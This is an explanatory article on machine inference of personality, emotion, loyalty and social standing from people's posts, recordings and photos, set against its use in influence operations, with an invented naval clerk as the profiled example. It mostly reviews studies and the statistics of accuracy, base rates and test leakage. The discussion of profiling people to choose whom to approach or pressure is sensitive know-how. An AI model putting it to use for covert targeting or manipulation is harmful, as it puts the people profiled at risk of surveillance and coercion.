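# Machine inference of psychological states for targeting and influence operations

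## What is inferred, from what, and how it is checked

Machine inference of psychological states is the use of computers to judge what people are like, what they feel and where their loyalties lie, from material such as messages, recordings and photographs. "States" here includes lasting traits and attitudes as well as moods. Researchers have worked on it since the late 1990s, mostly for hiring, marketing and health care. It also interests people who run influence operations, because a profile might show them whom to approach and what to say. An influence operation is an organised and often concealed effort to change what people believe or do for the operator's ends. People with no training in psychology or statistics can now use the technique through large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems that are trained on large amounts of text and answer in words.

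Ilse Maren, an invented example, works in the supply office of a naval base. One Sunday she posts on social media, "Third weekend in a row. Someone has to keep this place running." That evening she cancels dinner with a friend in a short voice note, speaking fast and ending with a laugh. Her profile photograph shows her in a small kitchen beside an expensive-looking racing bicycle. An analyst who wanted to influence people at the base might ask what her personality is like, how she feels that evening, how loyal she is to the navy, and what her social standing is. These questions differ in how long the answer stays true, whether anyone besides Ilse could know it, and whether experts agree on what a right answer would be.

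### Personality, emotion, loyalty and social position

Personality consists of traits, which are lasting tendencies such as being anxious or sociable. A state is a passing condition, such as being angry or tired now. People's states often don't match their traits. *Twenty Years of Personality Computing* (2025), a survey of the field, points out that an introvert at ease in lively company may behave like an extravert for an evening. Similarly, one weary post may reflect a tiring weekend more than the writer's character. No official record lists anyone's personality, but friends and colleagues see a good deal of it, and academic psychologists broadly agree on how to describe it.

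Ilse's emotion on Sunday evening is a state, so it may be gone by Monday. Her felt emotion is what she would report feeling, and her perceived emotion is what listeners think she feels. Her friend may hear the laugh at the end of the voice note as cheerful when Ilse is close to tears, and nobody can look up afterwards what she felt.

Loyalty usually lasts longer than a mood but is harder to define than a trait. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy provisionally defines it as a practical disposition to persist in an attachment that a person values for its own sake, where persisting may require sacrifice. On that definition a post is weak evidence, since posting requires almost no sacrifice. The object of the loyalty also matters. As feudal monarchy weakened, subjects who despised a corrupt king but wanted to avoid a charge of treason separated their loyalty to the crown from their loyalty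 to the man. Ilse may likewise love the navy and loathe her commander, which would explain her post as well as simple pride or resentment would. No public record would show which explanation is right, and she may have good reason to hide the answer.

Social position is the most public of the four. Its classical indicators are education, occupation and income, according to *Issues to Consider When Measuring and Applying Socioeconomic Position Quantitatively*, and a university or payroll office usually has each of them on file. Researchers disagree about how to turn these indicators into a class, and *Inequalities in health* lists several rival schemes. The British Registrar General's scheme sorts occupations into six groups ranked by prestige, while the Erikson and Goldthorpe scheme groups them by terms of employment without ranking them. A model could therefore get Ilse's job and salary right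 and still put her in the "wrong" class if the analyst had a different scheme in mind.

### The Big Five and how a questionnaire scores them

The Big Five, the standard description of personality, scores everyone on five traits. Openness runs from conventional to curious and imaginative, conscientiousness from careless to organised, extraversion from reserved to sociable, agreeableness from antagonistic to cooperative, and neuroticism from calm to anxious. The popular Myers-Briggs test instead sorts people into 16 types. Computer scientists sometimes use it because labelled data are easy to find, though psychologists have consistently found it invalid, according to *Twenty Years of Personality Computing*.

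The scores come from questionnaires. *The Next Big Five Inventory (BFI-2)* (Soto and John, 2017) sets out one with 60 short statements, twelve for each trait. Respondents rate how well each statement describes them, from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). For extraversion, six statements describe high extraversion, such as being talkative, and six describe low extraversion, such as tending to be quiet. The scorer reverses each answer to the low-extraversion statements by subtracting it from 6, so that a 2 becomes a 4, and then averages all twelve.

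Suppose Ilse marks 4 for every upward statement and 2 for every downward one. Her extraversion score is 4.0, nearly one standard deviation above the average in Soto and John's internet sample of 1,000 people (mean 3.23, standard deviation 0.80). Reversing half the statements also guards against inflated scores from people who agree with everything, since someone who marks 4 for every statement scores 3.0, the midpoint.

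Even a careful questionnaire gives somewhat different scores when people retake it. When 110 students took the Big Five Inventory–2 (BFI-2) again after eight weeks, their two sets of trait scores had an average correlation of 0.80. Correlation, written r, measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together, from -1 through 0 (no linear relation) to 1. Shorter forms save time, but Colby College's *The Big Five Inventory–2 (BFI-2)* page, which offers versions with 30 and 15 items, recommends the full one for most studies because it is more reliable and more valid. AI research often uses shorter questionnaires. Zhu (2025), for example, tested language models on 555 interviews whose reference scores came from a ten-item questionnaire, with two items per trait.

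### From material to judgment

Ilse meant to complain, cancel a dinner and perhaps show off a bicycle, but she also left what personality researchers call behavioural residue. *What demographic attributes do our digital footprints reveal?* uses this term for traces people leave without meaning to describe themselves. Methods for turning such traces into a judgment fall into three generations, which overlap in time.

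The oldest method is to count words. A dictionary program sorts them into categories, such as negations or first-person pronouns, and a statistical formula relates the counts to questionnaire scores. The program does not need to interpret sentences. The method works, to the extent it does, because talkative people on average choose slightly different words from quiet people.

Facebook Likes allowed counting on a much larger scale. In *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) built a table with a row for each of 58,466 American volunteers and a column for each of 55,814 things they could have liked. A cell held 1 if the person had liked the thing and 0 if not. They compressed the columns into 100 components, each a weighted blend of Likes that tend to occur together. They then fitted a regression, a formula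 that weights the components to match known scores as closely as possible, and tested it on volunteers left out of the fitting. Some of the most predictive Likes had no obvious link to what they predicted, such as liking curly fries, which went with high intelligence.

Those Facebook results are old but still cited. In 2013, predictions from Likes correlated with questionnaire scores at 0.43 for openness, 0.40 for extraversion, and between 0.17 and 0.30 for the other traits and satisfaction with life. Kosinski and colleagues noted that 0.43 was close to the openness questionnaire's own test-retest correlation of 0.50, which partly reflects how inconsistent the questionnaire was. Satisfaction with life had the lowest correlation, and they suspected this was because questionnaire scores vary with mood, while Likes accumulate slowly. Youyou and colleagues (2015), in *Computer-based personality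 judgments are more accurate than those made by humans*, reported r = 0.56 for judgments from Likes, against 0.49 for judgments by Facebook friends, in a sample of 86,220 volunteers. According to the University of Cambridge's *Facebook's Infection*, the model needed ten Likes to beat a colleague, 70 to beat a friend, 150 to beat a family member and 300 to beat a spouse. The comparison somewhat favored the model, because it was fitted to people's own questionnaire scores, which were also the measure of accuracy, while friends had only a ten-item form and their general impression. Both studies came a few years before the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that made Facebook profiling notorious.

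The second generation consists of classifiers trained for one task. The first classifier for personality in text dates from 2005. To build a classifier, researchers gather examples with known labels, such as recordings of speakers whose personality scores they have. They extract features such as pitch and rhythm, and a learning algorithm finds the boundary between high and low scorers. A classifier trained to detect extraversion in English blog posts can't be used on Ilse's photograph. More recent versions are language models that have been fine-tuned, or trained further, on examples of the one task.

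The third generation is zero-shot, meaning the analyst gives a general model the material and asks for a judgment without providing examples. Some models accept voice notes and photographs as well as posts. In *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026) had seven commercial LLMs score the Big Five personality traits from streams of thought and daily video diaries. The scores matched self-reports at least about as well as established benchmarks do, including ratings by people who know the person. Older text-analysis methods did much worse, according to the University of Michigan's *Say what’s on your mind*.

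Other studies have had less success. *Evaluating LLM Alignment on Personality Inference from Real-World Interview Data* (2025) compared direct questions, fine-tuning and regression on embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text) on the same interviews, and no correlation reached 0.26. In *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, zero-shot models did worst, and agreement with self-report rose as researchers customised the model. The newest method is not always the most accurate, and accuracy seems to depend heavily on what people were talking about in the material.

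Zero-shot use has certainly reduced the work required. Kosinski and colleagues needed questionnaires from tens of thousands of volunteers before they could use their formula to assess a stranger, whereas an analyst with a chatbot needs only the stranger's post. But those questionnaires also let them measure the formula's error. The chatbot's answer about Ilse is fluent, but its error rate for people like her has not been tested. If the analyst uses an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision, no company sees the request or can refuse it.

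### What counts as a right answer

Researchers test an inference by comparing it with an independent measure, called a criterion. The four kinds they use are self-reports, reports by acquaintances, recorded facts and labels from observers. Each leaves something out, and an accuracy figure means little unless the reader knows which criterion was used.

Inferences about personality are usually checked against self-reports, which leave out whatever people do not know about themselves or would rather not admit. The answers also depend on whom people compare themselves with. The most outgoing member of a shy circle may call herself an extravert, a distortion that the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) calls the reference-group effect.

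Acquaintances see behaviour that a questionnaire does not capture, but they see it in one setting and have no access to private thoughts. Soto and John compared 184 people's self-ratings with ratings by peers. Agreement ranged from 0.69 for extraversion, which is easy to observe, to 0.42 for openness, much of which is not visible to others. A model whose agreement with self-ratings is 0.4 would therefore roughly match a peer on openness but do much worse than one on extraversion.

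Recorded facts, such as a salary on a payroll, are the most reliable criterion, but they are available only when someone has kept a record. Some are also actually self-reports. Kosinski and colleagues took political views and relationship status from what users had entered on their profiles, and inferred sexual orientation from the field stating whom a user was interested in. A gay man who listed only women would have counted as heterosexual. Such records are therefore wrong about people who hide the trait in question, who may be the people an operator most wants to find.

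Observer labels are judgments by outsiders who examine the material. Kosinski and colleagues labelled ethnic origin by inspecting the profile pictures of 7,000 users. For emotion, these labels capture how a person comes across. If the labellers all hear a laugh as happy, a model that outputs "happy" is scored as correct even if the person felt something else.

Loyalty is hard to check by any of the four methods. A disloyal employee has good reason to lie on a questionnaire and to deceive colleagues. Records mostly cover people who were caught, and an observer who labels a post can only guess at the writer's loyalty from the same text the model uses.

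### From a profile to an effect

The profile is only a middle step in an influence operation, and evidence that one step works is not evidence that the next one does. Operators have to collect material about people, infer something from it, and choose whom to target and how to address or pressure them. They then have to tailor the message to what they know or have inferred about the recipient, deliver it to someone who will read it, and measure whether anyone thought or acted differently as a result.

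Writers on the subject easily slip from claims about prediction to claims about persuasion. Kosinski and colleagues suggested that insurance advertisements might stress security to neurotic users and threats to emotionally stable ones. The idea was reasonable, but their study measured prediction and tested no advertisements. *Twenty Years of Personality Computing* asserts, citing a single source, that personality algorithms had a powerful persuasive effect on voters in several elections. Even a high correlation between Likes and questionnaire results could not establish that. A model might judge Ilse's neuroticism perfectly, and she might still ignore the message written for anxious people or never read it. The operation might also succeed with a wrong profile, or with none, if the message would have worked on anybody at the base.

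## What an accuracy figure means for one person

A correlation of 0.30 between a model's scores and questionnaire scores describes a whole sample, and it isn't a percentage, although it looks like one. An analyst with a single post from Ilse needs to know how often such a judgment is right and how far off it is likely to be.

### From a correlation to hits

Suppose a model scores a large group for extraversion, and the analyst treats everyone above the median (the score that splits the group in half) as an extravert. If the model's scores and the true scores follow a joint normal distribution, the two-variable version of the bell curve, the chance that someone rated above the median really is above it equals

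1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

where arcsin(r) is the angle, in radians, whose sine is r. That gives about 60% at r = 0.30, 65% at 0.45 and 75% at 0.70, when tossing a coin would give 50%. Dunlap (1994), in *Generalizing the Common Language Effect Size Indicator to Bivariate Normal Correlations*, proposed this conversion for readers without statistics. A familiar case is height, which has a correlation of 0.40 between fathers and sons in data from 1896. A man of above-average height therefore has a 63% chance of having a son of above-average height.

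The formula comes from geometry. On a standard scale, a person's true score is r times the model's score plus a remainder unrelated to the model's score. If everyone is plotted with the model's score on the horizontal axis and the remainder on the vertical, the points form a round cloud that is equally dense in every direction. The people whom the model rates above the median fill the right half of the cloud, a span of 180 degrees. Those among them who truly are above the median fill a wedge of 90 degrees plus the angle whose sine is r. At r = 0.30 that angle is 17.5 degrees, so the wedge covers 107.5 of the 180 degrees, and about 60% of the people rated above the median truly are above it.

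Operators may care less about the median than about extremes, such as the most anxious tenth of a workforce. *Common language effect size for correlations* (Liu, Carlson and Kelley, 2019) extends the method to any cut-off, and the hit rate drops quickly as the cut-off rises. The table applies this calculation to the top tenth.

| Correlation | Rated above the median: chance of being above it | Rated in the top tenth: chance of being in it | Spread that remains |
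|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% | 100% |
| 0.30 | 60% | 22% | 95% |
| 0.45 | 65% | 29% | 89% |
| 0.70 | 75% | 47% | 71% |

The last column, √(1 − r²), is the fraction of the original uncertainty about a person that remains after the analyst sees the model's score. Using Soto and John's average and standard deviation for extraversion (3.23 and 0.80), an analyst who had read nothing could guess that Ilse falls between 2.43 and 4.03 and expect to be right about two times in three. Suppose a model with a correlation of 0.30 then rates her one standard deviation above average. The best estimate rises to only 3.47, and the two-in-three range becomes 2.71 to 4.23, which is only 5% narrower than before.

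The conversion also makes it easier to see how much two judges differ. In the 2015 comparison, the correlation was 0.56 for judgments based on Facebook Likes and 0.49 for judgments by Facebook friends, or about 69 hits in 100 against 66. Some studies report R², the square of the correlation, so the reader has to take the square root before converting. For example, an R² of 0.09 is a correlation of 0.30.

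### Noisy questionnaires

A low correlation can come from the questionnaire rather than the model. If people's scores change from one month to the next, even a perfect judge of character could not match them. Statisticians call this attenuation, and Charles Spearman described it more than a century ago. The measured correlation equals the correlation a perfectly consistent questionnaire would give, multiplied by the square root of the real questionnaire's reliability. Reliability is how consistently the questionnaire ranks the same people, for instance when they retake it.

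*Measurement error in "big five factors" personality assessment* pooled 848 such retest results. Average reliability ranged from 0.69 for agreeableness to 0.76 for extraversion, so even a model that measured everyone's traits exactly would correlate with their questionnaire scores at only about 0.83 to 0.87. Short questionnaires can be less reliable. *The Ten-Item Personality Inventory (TIPI)*, a 2023 review, lists retest results for 17 versions of one popular short form, with averages from 0.61 to 0.92. At a reliability of 0.61, a perfect model would reach a correlation of no more than 0.78.

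Attenuation can fairly explain some of the weakness in these correlations, but not much. In the interview study that used a ten-item questionnaire, no correlation reached 0.26. Even if the questionnaire's reliability was as low as 0.61, correcting for it means dividing by 0.78, the square root of 0.61, which raises the figure only to about 0.33. The correction also accounts only for random error. People who flatter themselves in the same way each time get consistent scores that are still wrong.

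Noise in questionnaire scores does further damage when researchers train a model on them, because the model may learn the noise along with the trait. Gell, Eickhoff and colleagues (2024), in *How measurement noise limits the accuracy of brain-behaviour predictions*, predicted test scores from brain scans and then added random error to the scores. When reliability fell from about 0.9 to 0.6, R² for overall cognitive ability fell from 0.23 to 0.12. A zero-shot model isn't trained on the questionnaire scores, so noise in them lowers its measured accuracy but not its ability to judge people.

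### Inflated scores

Other faults inflate accuracy figures, and they are probably more common in this field than faults that lower them. The crudest is to report a percentage without saying what always guessing the most common answer would have scored. Li, Guan and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Understand You Better?*, examined three public sets of social media posts whose writers had stated their Myers-Briggs type. In the test portion of one set, from the data-sharing site Kaggle, 1,487 of the 1,735 writers called themselves "intuitive" and the rest "sensing". A program that answered "intuitive" every time would be right for 86% of them.

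*Personality Profiling* (Watt, Mitchell and Tuke, 2023) compares its results on Twitter users with a baseline that always guesses the most common personality type. The best model got the full four-letter type right 20.95% of the time, compared with 15.31% for the baseline and 6.25% for random guessing. The model got at least two of the four letters right 89.64% of the time, and the baseline 87.20%. An advertiser could truthfully call the model "nearly 90% accurate", but on that measure it is barely better than giving everyone the same answer.

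One remedy is to report the area under the curve (AUC). For a model that separates extraverts from introverts, the AUC is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen extravert as more extraverted than a randomly chosen introvert. A program that gives everybody the same answer gets 0.5, even if one group is much larger than the other. Watt and colleagues' best model averaged 0.67.

A subtler fault is test-set leakage, in which information about the test cases reaches the model before the test. The score then doesn't show how well the model would do on new people. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) found that a model with 99.6% accuracy had been trained on data containing all 753 test cases and their answers. LLMs are especially prone to leakage because their training text may include test sets posted online.

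In studies of personality and mood, information often leaks between the training and test sets because both contain the same writer. If a researcher splits a collection by post, some of Ilse's posts land in each set, and the model can score well by recognising her style. *Early Linguistic Pattern of Anxiety from Social Media Using Interpretable Linguistic Features* (2026) cites evidence that this adds 5 to 10 percentage points in authorship tasks, and notes that many studies still split their data this way. Sometimes the text itself reveals the answer. Li and colleagues found phrases such as "My type is…" in 31% of the Kaggle material they checked.

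Researchers can also leak the answers through their own choices. *Data Leakage and Evaluation Issues in Micro-Expression Analysis* (Varanka, Li and colleagues, 2022) examined programs that read emotion from split-second facial movements. The most common error it found was using the test data to decide when to stop training. Once the team fixed this leak, methods that had scored close to 80 fell to around 50 on the F1 scale, which runs to 100 and penalises both misses and false alarms. The problem also occurs outside psychology. Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* keeps a running list of affected papers, which had reached 648 across 30 fields by May 2024.

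Picking the best of many models inflates the score even if every model is tested fairly. If 20 programs tossed coins to decide whether each of 100 people is an extravert, the luckiest program would be right about 59% of the time on average, which is what a real correlation of nearly 0.30 would produce. With 10,000 people to judge, the luckiest would be right about 51% of the time. Trying 20 wordings of the same request to a chatbot and picking the best can inflate the score in the same way.

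*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) measured this effect in 2,047 real datasets. Keeping the best of ten random starting points, as judged on the test data, raised the AUC by 0.045 on average, but the gain disappeared in datasets of 5,000 cases or more. The datasets were tables of numbers and categories, and Roth leaves open how far the result applies to text and images. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) showed a similar problem in language model rankings when developers privately test many variants and publish the best one. Choosing the model on one set of people and reporting its score on another avoids this problem. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) used this kind of split to check its correction for the part of the top score that is due to luck.

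### When the target is rare

The rarer a trait is, the more accurate a program can be by assuming that nobody has it. In a hypothetical organisation of 100,000 people, 100 of whom are disloyal, a program that clears everybody is 99.9% accurate but finds none of the disloyal people.

If the security office had a much better test, one that was right 90% of the time for loyal and disloyal people alike, it would flag 90 of the 100 disloyal people. It would also flag 10% of the 99,900 loyal ones, which is 9,990 people. Fewer than one in a hundred of the 10,080 people flagged would be disloyal. This would happen even with the test working as described, because loyal people far outnumber disloyal ones.

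The base rate is the share of a population that has the property being looked for, and its effect is easy to work out using odds. Before the test, the odds that a given employee is disloyal are 1 to 999. A disloyal person is nine times as likely as a loyal one to be flagged (90% against 10%), so a flag multiplies the odds by nine, giving 9 to 999, or 1 to 111. If investigators already had grounds to think the odds were even, the same flag would raise the odds to 9 to 1.

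The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) considered a hypothetical lie detector that catches half of all liars. If half of a group of criminal suspects were guilty, 81% of those it flagged would be guilty. If one in 1,000 employees in a screening programme were a serious risk, 0.4% of those it flagged would be serious risks. The council calculated that the base rate mattered more than either the test's accuracy or the strictness of its threshold.

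Moving the threshold only trades one kind of error for another. In a second hypothetical case, the National Research Council imagined 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, and a test more accurate than the Council believed the polygraph could be. The test flags 1,606 people when its threshold is set to catch eight of the spies. When the threshold is set to avoid flagging innocent people, the test flags 41 people and classifies more than 99.5% of the employees correctly, but it misses eight of the ten spies.

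A second test helps if its errors are independent of the first test's errors. Applied to the invented list of 10,080 names, another test with 90% accuracy would leave 1,080 names, of which 81 (7.5%) would belong to disloyal people. But two models given the same weary post from Ilse are likely to make the same error, so their agreement would add little evidence.

### Advertisers and interrogators

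How useful that list of 10,080 is depends on what its owner plans to do with it. Sending a message only to the people on the list would reach 90 of the 100 disloyal staff with about a tenth as many messages as messaging all staff, and a loyal person who receives one may just ignore it. But interrogating or dismissing everyone on the list would mean doing so to 111 loyal employees for every disloyal one.

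Tailoring messages can also increase responses overall while making them less likely for many individuals. Suppose, for illustration, that a message that fits the recipient's personality raises the chance of a response by 2 percentage points, and one that doesn't fit lowers it by 2. If the profile is right 60% of the time, the average gain is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.4 percentage points. Across a million recipients, that means 4,000 extra responses, which may well cover the cost of the profiling. But tailoring made a response less likely for 400,000 of those people, and the advertiser doesn't know which ones.

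The average gain at 60% accuracy also disappears if people find poorly fitting messages creepy or absurd and this lowers their response rate by 3 points instead of 2. An advertiser can at least test for this by sending tailored messages to a random half of the audience and a standard message to the other half. If about 10% of people respond to the standard message, a difference of 0.4 points would be clear with 500,000 people in each group, but with 500 it would be indistinguishable from chance.

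An interrogator is profiling one person. At 60% accuracy, that profile has a four in ten chance of being wrong, and correct profiles of other people don't make up for the mistake. The interrogator also has no comparison group. If the profile describes Ilse as resentful and the interrogator treats her accordingly, she may well begin to sound resentful, even if she didn't feel that way when she walked in.

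## Personality judged against questionnaires

Until recently, the best summary of how well computers judge personality was an average correlation of about 0.30 with people's own questionnaire scores, which researchers calculated in 2024 by pooling 534 results from 42 studies. They also pooled studies of human judges, covering 24,124 people in 30 samples, and found agreement ranging from 0.38 for neuroticism to 0.57 for openness. The humans and the programs judged different people from different material, so their results are only roughly comparable. An earlier review limited to written language found correlations of 0.26 to 0.30, depending on the trait.

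In *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users*, Peters and Matz (2023) gave two early general-purpose chatbots, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the latest 200 status updates of each of 1,000 Facebook users who had completed a 100-item questionnaire. The average correlation with the questionnaires was 0.27 for GPT-3.5 and 0.31 for GPT-4, compared with 0.37 for earlier programs that researchers had trained on Facebook text. The chatbots were a little less accurate, but they needed no training examples, and most of their correlations came close to the maximum well before the 200th update.

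The models' errors differed by sex. Women in the sample described themselves as only slightly more agreeable than men did, while GPT-4 rated them as much more agreeable. The correlation between being a woman and scoring as agreeable, calculated from the published test statistics, was about 0.07 in the questionnaires and 0.40 in GPT-4's ratings. Women reported clearly higher neuroticism than men, but the models' ratings showed no significant difference. Peters and Matz could not tell whether the models had learned a stereotype or women revealed more of themselves on Facebook. The models ranked people about equally well within each sex, so the distortion mainly affects comparisons between a man and a woman.

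Slightly newer models did no better on the same kind of material. In *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models*, Marengo and Settanni (2025) used GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro to rate the personalities of 1,214 Italians from two years of their Facebook posts. Even after the researchers combined ratings from both models and several time points, correlations with questionnaire scores ranged only from 0.18 for neuroticism to 0.31 for openness. The use of a ten-item questionnaire probably explains some of the low correlations. But the two models' ratings agreed much more closely with each other (0.58 to 0.83) than with the questionnaire scores, which suggests that the models share many of the same errors.

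### Two results from 2026

In 2026, two teams published results that seem hard to reconcile. Wright and colleagues' results were the more encouraging for zero-shot use. They tested seven commercial models, whose scores matched self-reports about as well as ratings by friends and relatives typically do. Averaging the models' scores produced a closer match than individual models achieved. The scores also helped predict people's daily behaviour and mental health outcomes.

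The University of Michigan's *Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell* opens with the idea that AI may understand people better than their close family and friends do. But it later explains that the study, of more than 160 people, did not test the models against friends or family, and that the benchmark came from other studies. It also notes that the researchers did not test whether accuracy varied by age, gender or race.

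By contrast, people outperformed an older model in a direct comparison described in *Mind Reading or Misreading?* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2025). In the experiment, 155 Czech participants each wrote four short letters, such as a complaint and an apology. The writers' partners and two outside raters all judged personality better than GPT-4, which often rated people "high" on a trait and rarely "low".

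Some of the same researchers went back to the people who had kept video diaries to study psychopathology, patterns of feeling and behaviour that cause distress or impairment, such as constant worry or acting on impulse (Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues, 2026, *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries*). For about two weeks, 108 adults spent roughly a minute a day describing the day's most significant event, and at the end of each day they rated themselves on 81 statements. Six models scored the transcripts for five kinds of problem, and the team averaged the six models' scores for each.

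When the team compared one person with another, the models' ratings correlated with the daily self-ratings at 0.42 on average. This is close to the 0.43 to 0.45 that earlier reviews give for agreement between people's ratings of themselves and ratings by those who know them. The models also tracked changes within a person, with an average correlation of 0.28. For example, when someone reported more negative emotion than usual on a given day, the models tended to rate that person's negative emotion higher too. A single questionnaire about lasting traits can't show such changes, but with a correlation this low, the models would still miss or misjudge many of them.

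Several features of the study helped the models. The diary and the self-rating covered the same day, and the researchers asked people how they had behaved and felt. When Ringwald and colleagues instead compared the models' ratings with a questionnaire from the start of the study, the average correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.28. They had also aimed for a sample in which half the participants had a history of mental health treatment. Those participants probably differed from one another more than members of the general public do, which would make them easier to tell apart. The team's statistical method also filters out some day-to-day noise, which tends to produce higher correlations than the simpler calculation most other studies use.

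The participants also controlled what they revealed. The models' ratings of antagonism, or hostile behaviour towards others, reflected milder behaviour than the self-ratings did. Ringwald and colleagues suggest that people don't bring up such behaviour when they talk about their day but will admit it when asked. The models' scores for negative emotion correlated at 0.54 with ratings from clinical interviews, but their scores for antagonism did not correlate significantly. Neither did the participants' own daily ratings of antagonism, so the models may not be the cause.

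The second team found zero-shot judgments much less accurate. Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models*, used transcripts of interviews with 518 people, mostly about stressful experiences and how they coped. When the team asked GPT-5 mini for Big Five scores, the highest correlation with questionnaire scores was 0.158, for conscientiousness, and the correlation for extraversion was slightly negative. On conscientiousness and agreeableness, the model was off by an average of more than 1.4 points on a 1-to-5 scale. Giving everyone the sample's average score would have produced smaller errors.

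The results changed when the team fine-tuned another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 mini, on four-fifths of the interviews and their questionnaire scores and tested it on the rest. In the better of two runs, the correlation was 0.718 for conscientiousness and 0.631 for agreeableness.

### Why the results differ

Zero-shot models did well with diaries and badly with interviews, even though the interviewees produced more text, averaging nearly 3,000 words each compared with about 1,800 for the diary keepers. The subject probably matters more than the amount of text. Someone describing a frightening fire is likely to sound anxious whatever her usual temperament, and a model may mistake the subject of the interview for the speaker's personality. The diary keepers chose their own subjects on about 15 different days, so one bad day had less influence on the result.

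Other studies suggest that personality is easier to infer from text people write in answer to questions about it. *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* found that writing prompts aimed at a particular trait gave better agreement with self-reports than general prompts did, because the answers contained more information about that trait. Di Cursi and colleagues describe a study in which 600 Americans chatted with GPT-4. Correlations averaged about 0.44 to 0.45 when the chatbot set out to assess personality, and were lowest when it acted as an ordinary assistant.

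Matšenas, Lello and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Assess Personality?*, had a chatbot hold 20 short conversations with each participant, four for each trait. The resulting scores correlated with those from a 50-item questionnaire at 0.38 for agreeableness and 0.58 for extraversion, the highest of the five traits. Only 33 people completed the study, so the true correlation for extraversion could plausibly be anywhere from 0.30 to 0.77. Participants rated the chatbot's profiles as accurate as the questionnaire's.

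An influence operator would usually have to work with people's talk about something other than their own personality. *From Tasks to Traits* (2026) tested this situation with 363 people in brief online group discussions, which simulated the exercises that some employers use to assess candidates. Gemini 2.0 Flash inferred personality from the transcripts, with correlations of 0.20 for openness, 0.12 to 0.16 for extraversion and agreeableness, and 0.07 to 0.11 for conscientiousness and emotional stability (the opposite of neuroticism). The result for conscientiousness was indistinguishable from chance. For most traits, trained human raters who read a sample of the same transcripts did somewhat worse. Such discussions may contain little information about personality. Ilse's post about working weekends isn't about her personality either, and it is much shorter than these discussions.

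| Material | Study | People | Correlations across traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group discussion of a task | *From Tasks to Traits* | 363 | 0.07 to 0.20 |
| Interviews about stress, zero-shot | Zhu and colleagues | 518 | −0.09 to 0.16 |
| Interviews about stress, fine-tuned | Zhu and colleagues | about 104 tested | −0.14 to 0.72 |
| Facebook posts in Italian | Marengo and Settanni | 1,214 | 0.18 to 0.31 |
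| Facebook posts | Peters and Matz | 1,000 | 0.22 to 0.33 |
| Daily diaries, scored for psychopathology | Ringwald and colleagues | 108 | 0.32 to 0.61 |
| Conversations designed to assess personality | Matšenas and colleagues | 33 | 0.38 to 0.58 |

The short questionnaire also lowered the interview results slightly. Zhu and colleagues estimated its reliability from how well the two items for each trait agreed, and got values from 0.43 for openness to 0.69 for conscientiousness. Correcting for this unreliability raises the zero-shot result for conscientiousness only from 0.158 to 0.19.

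The choice of model probably made some difference too, since GPT-5 mini is a small model and Wright and colleagues averaged seven models. But GPT-3.5 was much weaker than GPT-5 mini and still averaged 0.27 on Facebook posts. In *Benchmarking Personality Inference in Large Language Models Using Real-World Conversations*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) had already tried four models, including two with about 70 billion parameters, on the stress interviews and found no correlation above 0.27. One of the models gave nearly the same trait scores each time they repeated the test, so the poor results did not come from random variation in its answers.

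More elaborate instructions have not reliably helped. Asking GPT-5 mini to reason step by step before scoring made almost no difference. When Di Cursi and colleagues added detailed descriptions of each trait to their requests, the five models they tested became more likely to mark a trait as present. No combination of model and instructions was consistently reliable across essays, Facebook updates and Reddit posts. *Personality Auto-Scoring with Large Language Models Using a Realistic Accuracy Model* found that instructions based on a theory of how people judge one another improved agreement with human raters for job interviews, but gave much the same results as simpler instructions for interviews about people's life stories.

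The main obstacle is probably the weak relationship between what people happen to write and how they describe themselves on a questionnaire, rather than the models' knowledge of psychology. Liu (2026), in *From Five Dimensions to Many*, gave models the Big Five answers of 816 people and had them predict the same people's responses on nine other psychological scales. The models reproduced the relationships between the scales almost as well as algorithms trained on the data. In *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, models trained to predict direct evaluations of people's narratives reached an average correlation of 0.83 with those evaluations. Stronger models released since these studies may infer more from the same text, but they can't recover information the text doesn't contain.

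### Testing the 0.718 result

If it holds up, a correlation of 0.718 is remarkable for a model judging conscientiousness from an interview about stress. At that level, about 75% of the people the model rates above the median for conscientiousness also score above it on the questionnaire. The correlation is slightly higher than the 0.69 that Soto and John found between self-ratings and peers' ratings of extraversion, the trait on which the two agreed most. Correcting for noise in the short questionnaire raises the model's correlation to about 0.86.

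The figure is uncertain because the test included only about 104 people, but the small sample doesn't account for it. The true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.61 to 0.80. The figure is also the highest of 70 reported, from 14 combinations of method and settings for each of five traits. Picking the highest inflates a result, but the other fine-tuning run reached 0.686 for the same trait, so luck in a single run doesn't account for the figure either.

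Other traits were less stable. The correlation for extraversion was 0.389 in one run and 0.172 in the other, with the same settings. For openness, it was slightly negative in both. The researchers also split the interviews into training and test sets only once, and a different split might have produced noticeably different figures.

A more serious concern is that the team pooled interviews from five earlier studies, of firefighters, patients with multiple sclerosis, people recruited after an injury or traumatic event, first-year college students, and other adults from the community. Each study had its own questions, and firefighters talk about firefighting, so a model can easily tell which group a transcript comes from. If the groups differ in average conscientiousness, the model can do fairly well by learning each group's average, without learning anything about how conscientious people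 talk.

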